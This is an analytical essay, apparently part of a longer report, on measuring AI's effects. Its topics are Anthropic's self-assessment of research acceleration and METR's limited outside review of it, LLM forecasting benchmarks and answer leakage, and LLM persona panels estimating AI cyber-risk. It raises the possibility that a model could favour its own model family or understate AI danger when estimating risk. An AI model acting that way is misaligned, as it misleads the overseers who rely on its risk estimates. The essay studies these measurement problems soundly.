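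Several staff also estimated their own daily speed-up, and all of their estimates were lower than GPT-5's. The developers in 2025 had overestimated their own speed-up, so an even higher estimate from a model is not reassuring. Using a rival company's model did not prevent the high estimate, and the likely causes are unrelated to favouritism. For example, GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work.

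Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, were common too. For one employee, they made up 3.5 of eight sampled code changes and about 47 per cent of the estimated unaided time. Time spent away from the agent reduces the overall gain further. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done, even if all the code is worth having. Epoch AI, a research group that also uses language models to estimate unaided engineering time, likewise calls its result an upper bound.

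### How Anthropic measures its own acceleration

AI companies face the same measurement problem, with more at stake. Anthropic has a risk threshold that is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so it has to estimate how much its own models speed up its research.

In an early survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive. By February 2026, the company's models had reached the top of most of its tests for automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low then rested mainly on a survey of 16 people. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence,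 including its own tests.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent said it had quadrupled their output, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real figure was lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic estimated that its research as a whole was moving less than twice as fast.

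Those numbers can all be right because they measure different things. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how they might fit together, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But research also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not supply. If labour has a weight of 0.55, the pace of research rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

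The result depends on what the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, although that estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for this lowers the multiple for code output from 8 to 4.4, and the multiple for the researcher's gain to about 2. Kwa also discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Anthropic had added a test called CoBench by September 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards). In this test, a model is given the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model call grades the answer against the cause that the engineers found. This is much less circular than estimating time savings, because the grader has a real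 answer to compare with.

Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites a score of 62.8 per cent from the company's August report. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests the test may be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That may be right, but accepting it means trusting staff impressions over a test with an answer key.

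CoBench measures what a model can do. To measure how much faster research is going, Anthropic relies on internal indicators, many of which it removed from the public version of the August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that report described signs of acceleration. The system card says there is still no sustained doubling caused by AI, but warns that the indicators lag and could miss a very recent change.

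Anthropic also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. After a jump with Mythos Preview, its models have improved at about the same rate as before. This steady trend is only weak evidence that AI is contributing little, because research may be getting harder. Anthropic says that using AI has been a key factor in keeping up the current rate. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, then AI would already be doubling the rate of progress, and the trend would still look steady.

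METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, but also ran a few tests of its own. The model was very good at speeding up the training of a small language model, but below expert level at open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

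METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains when they reported a fourfold increase. But it did not examine how Anthropic turns such reports into an overall figure for the pace of research, or try to verify whether the model had crossed the company's thresholds. The claim that AI has not yet doubled that pace therefore depends on Anthropic's own measurements, many of which outsiders cannot see.

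## Language models predict AI results, including their own

Nobody could check most of Claude's estimates of how much time it saved, because the same work was never done without it. A forecast is easier to check, unless it concerns a risk that may never materialise. If a model predicts in March that an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of reaching some benchmark score by December, the December results will show whether the system reached it, regardless of the model's assumptions about AI.

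Forecasters usually grade such predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the system reaches the mark, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is not enough for a good score. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecast of 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

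### Models against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on a test called ForecastBench. Questions generated from data such as share prices count for half the score, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites count for the other half. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model with a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

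By July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

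"Indistinguishable" does not mean equal, and the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute estimates how those people would do on today's questions, and admits that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that this compares improving machines with people's performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

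Another problem is that entrants receive the current market price on market questions, and that price already reflects what human bettors think. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

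The two tests are good evidence that the best AI systems now roughly match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but questions about AI's effects often differ from these. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons, whereas the effects of AI on employment may take years to appear. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI has caught up on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. An example is how much AI progress would slow if a government required licences for large models. Nobody can observe progress both with and without the requirement to make the comparison.

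ForecastBench's July results also group questions by source, not subject, so they don't show whether the systems forecast AI as well as they forecast share prices.

### Leaked answers and badly chosen questions

Many researchers test models' forecasting on events that have already happened, because waiting for new outcomes is slow. This method, called backtesting, relies on the model not knowing what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are hard to trust because the answers can leak in many ways, and that even results without leaks may not carry over to real forecasting.

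*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes feature leakage from parametric leakage. Feature leakage comes from the material the model reads. A search for background on a March question may return an article from June, or a March data series that a statistics office corrected in May. Parametric leakage occurs when the model's training text already described the outcome. Researchers can fix feature leakage by hiding everything published after the forecast date, but that doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

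Surprisingly little leakage can make a model appear to match superforecasters. Suppose a model would score 0.101 without leakage, as GPT-4.5 did. If the answers to a fifth of the questions leak, and the model scores a perfect 0 on those, its average falls to 0.8 × 0.101, or 0.081. That equals the superforecasters' score, even though the model is no better at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, cites this problem as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on backtests.

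The choice of questions can give answers away too. Someone who collects resolved questions in 2026 might include "Will an AI prove this conjecture before 2030?" A "no" cannot resolve until 2030, so every question of that type in the collection has the answer "yes". Rare events also distort scores. If 95 per cent of questions resolve "no", a forecaster who says 5 per cent every time scores about 0.05 without reading any of them. Lower scores are better, but this one can't be compared with the superforecasters' 0.081 because the questions were different.

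The answers to forecasting questions about AI are especially likely to be correlated. If a hundred questions are about whether models will pass different benchmark thresholds, most of the answers depend on how fast AI improves in general. A forecaster who correctly assumes fast progress will therefore get a very high score for what is close to a single guess.

### Predicting their own success

A model's forecast of its own performance is highly self-referential, but researchers can easily check it by having the model attempt the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they were more likely to complete.

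Those two findings are compatible. Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 90 per cent on 50 tasks and at 70 per cent on another 50, but succeeds on 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. It has correctly identified the easier group, but its average forecast is 80 per cent and its success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose also that each success earns £1 and each failure costs £1. The model's estimates would lead it to accept all 100 tasks, and it would break even. With accurate estimates, it would accept only the first 50 and earn £20. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the models' decisions were likewise reasonable given their estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic.

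Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although newer and larger Claude models were. Reasoning models did about the same as other models or worse. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, even though the work so far should have helped them judge their chances. After seeing examples of their own past failures, some models became more cautious and made better decisions, but others did not.

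Barkan and colleagues tested models from before the latest generation, and current models may predict their own limits more accurately. But only a new test would show that, and a developer who can run the test has little need for the model's prediction. Developers are most tempted to rely on the prediction for projects that take weeks or are too dangerous to try, and success on short, safe tasks is weak evidence about those projects.

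### Which AI research will work?

Research groups have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so a model that could predict which ideas would work best would be valuable even if it were often wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and descriptions of two competing ideas, asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks, and compared the answers with experimental results. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task chose correctly in 64 per cent of pairs about language processing, while human experts chose correctly in 49 per cent. Like the experts, models without the special training did no better than chance.

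To deal with leakage, they also tested the system on new, unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in its training text. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach by training much smaller models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

Benchmark results are good ground truth for a narrow question. They don't depend on what the judge model or anyone else thinks of an idea, but they can't show that the idea was worth pursuing. A half-point improvement on an old leaderboard scores higher than a failed attempt at something important. *TastyBench* tries to measure importance by ranking papers by how quickly they gather citations, using the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over time. This method needs no experts, but papers also gather citations because their authors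 are famous or their topic is fashionable.

### When expert opinion is the answer key

Safety research is even harder, because much of it concerns future systems that nobody can experiment on yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) therefore uses experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals by human researchers, had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have motivated them, and used the same model to write 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test keeps only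 confident judgements where the two scores differed by at least 2 points, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would match the labels on 77 per cent of them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Someone guessing would match between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20. Fable 5 scored just above that range, and the other 18 models scored within it. If all 19 models were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would score above that range is more than a third. The 92 pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, so they contain less information than 92 separate comparisons would. Somewhat in Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

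Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to known weaknesses in judge models. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three verdicts.

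The test's design may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and Opus 4.6 graders discarded the ones they considered weaker before any researcher saw them. This probably removed the differences in quality that Opus 4.6 could recognise and left the researchers to judge the ones it had missed. A Claude model might do better on unfiltered proposals, which are what a research group would normally have.

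A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection for the human researchers, who each had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total.

The more fundamental limit is that the labels record which proposals experts prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. Suppose the experts' choice was the more valuable project in 70 per cent of pairs. A judge with perfect foresight would then match the labels 70 per cent of the time and score below the human estimate of 77 per cent. A model that had only learned the habits of this group of researchers could score higher than both. Wen's experts did no better than chance when their answers were checked against experimental results,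 which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although their task was different.

Outcomes could settle only some of the experts' arguments. When Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Experiments can test those expectations. Another 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and experiments can't determine how much weight each deserves.

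### The human forecasters were too slow

Holding models to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair, and people have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

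The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds. He had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most people expected a lower score, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

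Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about AI's capabilities and roughly right about its economic effects, so a good record on one is not a reason to trust them on the other.

Some of the capability forecasts were also good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual result was 40.7. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The forecasters were predicting at most a year ahead, which probably helped.

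Todd's ranking of the groups deserves some caution because all of his questions come from the same 18 months of fast progress. Anyone who is always optimistic about AI will do well in such a period, and company leaders have commercial reasons to be always optimistic. They may have understood the technology better than everyone else, but this record can't distinguish that from a constant bias that happened to match events, and their forecasts for a slow year would be a better test.

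The same record is a reason to worry that models will also underestimate AI progress. They learned about AI largely from text written before the latest advances, by people who expected too little. A whole panel of models could easily inherit that error. Publishing a separate score for questions about AI would show whether this has happened.

### Forecasts that change the result

Even a perfect record on such questions would leave one problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of accountancy firms would adopt some AI tool if nobody published a forecast, and that every extra point in a published forecast persuades another half a per cent of firms to follow the crowd:

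outcome = 20 + 0.5 × forecast

If a forecaster publishes a prediction that 20 per cent of firms will adopt the tool, 30 per cent will adopt it. If the situation repeats and the forecaster corrects the figure each time, a forecast of 30 per cent leads to 35 per cent adoption, a forecast of 35 leads to 37.5, and the numbers settle at 40. A forecast of 40 per cent is exactly right, though the forecast itself causes half of the adoption.

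Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed the general theory in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that a forecast is performatively stable if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on it. The idea is older in economics. Sociologists have argued that a famous formula for pricing options became accurate partly because traders used it.

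A forecast can also lower the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of cyberattacks prompts companies to improve their defences, the outcome might be 60 − 0.5 × forecast, and a forecast of 40 again comes true. So when a forecast of 40 proves correct, the outcome without any forecast could have been 20, 40 or 60. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the forecast raised the outcome, lowered it or had no effect.

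*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests and still have the largest average error of any in its class when its influence on outcomes is taken into account. For example, a forecast that a start-up has a 50 per cent chance of survival might make its investors so nervous that the chance really becomes 50 per cent, while a forecast of 100 per cent might keep them calm, so that the company survives. Both forecasts would be calibrated, but the first would have a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of zero.

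To measure the influence, a forecaster could publish different figures to comparable groups. If accountancy firms in one region see a forecast of 30 per cent and those in another see 50, adoption will be 35 and 45 per cent respectively. The 20-point difference in the forecasts causes a 10-point difference in adoption, which gives the 0.5 in the equation. Subtracting the forecast's effect from either result gives the original 20 per cent. Deliberately publishing a wrong forecast is awkward, so a sealed forecast that nobody acts on may be more practical.

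Circularity becomes a problem as soon as a laboratory relies on a model to predict research results. If the laboratory tests only the ideas that the model rates highly, it never learns which of the rejected ideas would have worked, so the model's record omits these missed opportunities. Testing a small random sample of the rejected ideas would reveal some of them, but it would mean running some experiments that the model predicts will fail.

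## Language models stand in for experts on AI cyber risk

Governments and AI companies want some numbers that can never be checked against an outcome, as a forecast of next year's benchmark scores can. For example, nobody can observe the probability that a criminal gang with a better AI system would get past a typical hospital's defences. Engineers handle such questions by building a risk model, which breaks a harm into smaller quantities that experts can estimate one at a time.

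Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for attacks ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four quantities:

expected damage per year = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The attack has three steps, with chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. The overall chance is 10 per cent, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each chance by a fifth, to 60, 48 and 60 per cent, the expected damage rises by 73 per cent, to about $35 million. In the same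 way, a modest error in every factor can produce a very large error in the total.

Incident records give a rough idea of the numbers without AI, although attackers rarely disclose failed attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on expert panels for the numbers with AI, as the nuclear industry does, but says that a direct mapping from AI capabilities to risk would be desirable.

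### What the human panels disagreed about

In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked security experts about a single step, whether a criminal group would succeed in creating malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 per cent without AI. The experts saw five of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a hacking test. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read, estimate, discuss and revise.

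The experts worked in two groups. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the same AI would help only a little, because real operations are messier than puzzles. People mostly agreed within each group. On the hardest puzzle, the three estimates in Group A were 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and both estimates in Group B were 38 per cent. Because the members of each group had talked with each other, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

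The larger study used nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached. These nine covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. Even for that scenario, each expert gave up to 50 sets of estimates in two rounds, each with a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

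The study also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the current state of the art, so the model was estimating how much damage attackers could do with an AI about as capable as itself. The prompts described a hypothetical AI by the hardest task it could complete, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking about Claude would.

### Five personas and a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, turned this idea into a full procedure and tested it. Fritz also co-authored the nine-scenario study. One language model plays five experts: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. A separate model call, acting as mediator, writes an anonymous summary of the spread of estimates and the main arguments, without recommending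 a value. The personas then revise their estimates, and the final estimate is the average of the revised ones.

Here is an invented panel estimating the chance that one step of an attack succeeds:

| Persona | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network defender | 30% | 36% |
| Malware analyst | 35% | 38% |
| AI security researcher | 45% | 44% |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 40% | 42% |
| Compliance officer | 70% | 50% |
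| Average | 44% | 42% |

The mediator reports that estimates run from 30 to 70 per cent and that one is much higher than the rest. The compliance officer persona then lowers its estimate by 20 points, and the others barely move. The average changes by only 2 points, but the standard deviation falls from about 16 points to 5, so the panel looks far more certain. If the true chance is 65 per cent, the compliance officer's first estimate was nearly correct and the discussion made it worse. This can happen in human panels too, but people may bring facts to the discussion that the others didn't know.

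The procedure is cheap and fast. In their revised paper, Lorenz and Fritz report that repeating the malware pilot with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69 and took five minutes. Repeating the nine-expert study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and took 11 minutes with either model. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months.

Because models are cheap to run, researchers can also change one assumption and run everything again. Unlike human experts, a model can answer each question without remembering its earlier answers. The revised paper includes an example from a different field, based on a human panel's 2019 estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by about 20 per cent. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that 20 per cent is the right amount, but a researcher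 can see how the new evidence changed the model's estimates without reconvening the panel.

### Testing answers that nobody can check

The real quantities can't be observed, so Lorenz and Fritz used tests that a good estimator should pass. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and had it estimate the missing one. They then removed information to see whether the estimates got worse. They also compared the model panels with human ones. The paper has two versions with different figures, so the table lists the version each figure comes from. The results are for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

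| Test | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated and real benchmark scores | 0.91 to 0.98 | Revised |
| Average error | 4.5 to 6.1 points | Revised |
| Stated ranges that contained the real score | 39% to 80% | Revised |
| Correlation on Cybench without names or descriptions | Near zero or negative | First |
| Correlation on Cybench with both | Above 0.85 | First |
| Average gap between the two human groups in the malware pilot | 16.6 points | First |
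| Average gap between GPT-5.1 and Group A | 5.0 points | First |
| Average gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and Group A | 12.8 points | First |

The revised version repeats the figures of 16.6 and 5.0. Its correlations are higher than the first version's 0.87 to 0.95, but it covers more agents, including much stronger ones. The best Cybench score in the first version's rationales was 55 per cent, while the revised table goes up to 93 per cent. Correlations tend to rise when scores are more spread out, so the average error is a better guide to accuracy.

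An average error of about 5 points is impressive, but the ranges contain the truth only 39 per cent of the time, which makes them too narrow by any usual standard. This matters because risk models carry the uncertainty in each factor through to the total, and decision-makers often care most about the high end of the resulting risk estimate.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. The 16.6-point gap is between groups of two to four people who disagreed about what puzzles show, so a model can easily be closer to one group than the groups were to each other. GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's. If they differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, they must have differed from Group B's by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still, but none of these differences show which group was right.

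### Evidence or reputation?

On Cybench, almost all of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems were being compared. This is partly due to the test's design, because without names or descriptions the panel has only an unlabelled list of the other scores, which isn't enough to work out the missing one. On BountyBench, a benchmark with three types of task, anonymous scores alone gave a correlation of about 0.82 in the first version, because some types are much harder than others. Full information raised the correlation above 0.92.

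Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models reason from the evidence they receive, but their own example makes this look doubtful. When model names were available, one persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than recent Claude models "but clearly stronger than o3-mini", and estimated about 30 per cent. Lorenz and Fritz call this estimate reasonable, but their table of real scores gives GPT-4o 12.5 per cent and o3-mini 22.5 per cent. The persona had ranked the two models by reputation, which put them in the wrong order.

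Several of the descriptions also summarise the result that the panel was supposed to estimate. Lorenz and Fritz generated the descriptions automatically from developers' documents and papers about the benchmarks. The Cybench entry for Claude 4 Opus mentions a "higher success rate", and the one for Mixtral mentions "modest unguided success". GPT-4o's entry mentions "solid unguided success", which may explain the estimate of 30 per cent. This is the same feature leakage that affects forecasting tests. It can't fully explain the high correlations, because the CyberGym descriptions are mostly free of such hints and both models still had correlations above 0.94 on that benchmark in the first version.

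Simple memorisation is also unlikely to explain the models' accuracy. In the revised version, when the models had to state Cybench scores from memory, their average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. The main-test errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, when the researchers kept only agents whose results came out after each model's training data ended.

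An AI's reputation is good evidence for predicting its benchmark score, because an AI that does well on one test usually does well on the next. But the hard part of a cyber risk estimate is predicting what criminals would do with the AI and how well their victims would resist. Knowing that one AI is generally better than another doesn't settle those questions, and this test doesn't measure how well the panel would answer them.

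Some of the agents also came from the same families as the models estimating their scores. Nine of the 20 agents in the revised Cybench table are Claude models, including Opus 4.1 itself, and five are from OpenAI. Lorenz and Fritz do not report testing whether either panel favoured its own family.

The small errors limit how large any favouritism could be. Opus 4.1's average error of 4.9 points over 20 agents adds up to 98 points. Even if all of that came from overrating the nine Claude models, the average bias would be about 11 points. Favouritism would be easy to test for properly, since GPT-5.1 estimated the same scores. If Opus 4.1 gave Claude models higher estimates than GPT-5.1 did, relative to the estimates for the other models, that would be a sign of favouritism. The test would not detect favouritism in the risk estimates, where a model might understate the danger from AI or overstate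 what AI can do.

### Do five personas count as five experts?

The choice of personas mostly doesn't affect the models' estimates. In the first version, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with identical "superforecaster" personas, and the estimates for the malware pilot changed by an average of only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Swapping the underlying model made more difference. The two models' estimates were on average 5.0 and 12.8 points from those of the same human group, so they must have been at least 7.8 points apart on average.

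Murray and colleagues found that a second round did not noticeably improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates, so they dropped it. One would expect this result if every persona already had the same knowledge. Averaging the personas' answers leaves their shared error in place, just as averaging repeated runs of one model does.

The models' estimates differ enormously when the answer has no upper limit. In the revised version, both panels estimated how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks on small firms, and how often, if attackers had an AI that could do the hardest of the selected Cybench tasks. The first two rows show the median estimates after the second round, and the last row shows their product.

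| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1 estimated that AI multiplies the number of attempts by about 4, while the human estimate was 6 and Opus 4.1's was 79. Someone who ran only the Opus panel would see five simulated specialists supporting a figure 19 times as high as the GPT panel's.

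The written reasons do little to explain the estimates. Both panels named the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of victims, but chose very different multipliers. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.5 sort 1,862 human and model rationales by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Adding those categories to the panel and the question explained only 1.8 per cent more of the variation in the estimates. This weakens the case for the method, since an audit trail is supposed to be one of its advantages.

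### When a model and a person read the question differently

One of the larger disagreements in the revised version was about wording. The briefing for the ransomware scenario said that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, averaging $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each model panel started from 30 per cent of that, or $165,000.

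Lorenz and Fritz treat the reading that gives $550,000 as the intended one, but the models' answer fits the question's wording better. When they reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every persona's initial estimate was within 6 per cent of $550,000. Much of the gap therefore came from the original wording, and a researcher who treated the human answers as ground truth would have marked the models down for reading the question literally.

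Opus 4.1's estimates got worse in the second round. The one persona that had read the question as intended, starting from $550,000, abandoned that reading because its estimate was far above the others. It cut the estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, writing that as an outlier it should "moderate downward". The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and noted that the others were probably answering a different question, as a good panel member should.

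In Murray and colleagues' own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each half the human figure, multiplying them would give an eighth of the human total. In the full risk model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The researchers therefore think their results for the other scenarios may be too low. Opus 4.1 overestimated the number of attackers, so no single correction would work for every model.

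People also became less certain as the hypothetical AI improved, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system in use. Claude's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could do a harder task, although the prompt said this AI could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their ranking of the tasks was wrong. Language models had produced part of that ranking, and an expert had checked a sample.

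In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that current AI makes attacks less damaging. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down, but the narrow ranges of the estimates also contributed. For example, suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is 10, but a small chance of a much larger number raises the average to 15. An estimate of 12 with AI, give or take 2, raises the most likely number but lowers the average to 12, so the risk model shows a fall in risk that nobody meant to predict.

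### Human experts get it wrong too

The human estimates also had faults. One of the nine experts gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of their figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate whatever the AI could do. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

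A study of biological risk provides stronger evidence, because part of its forecast can now be checked. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

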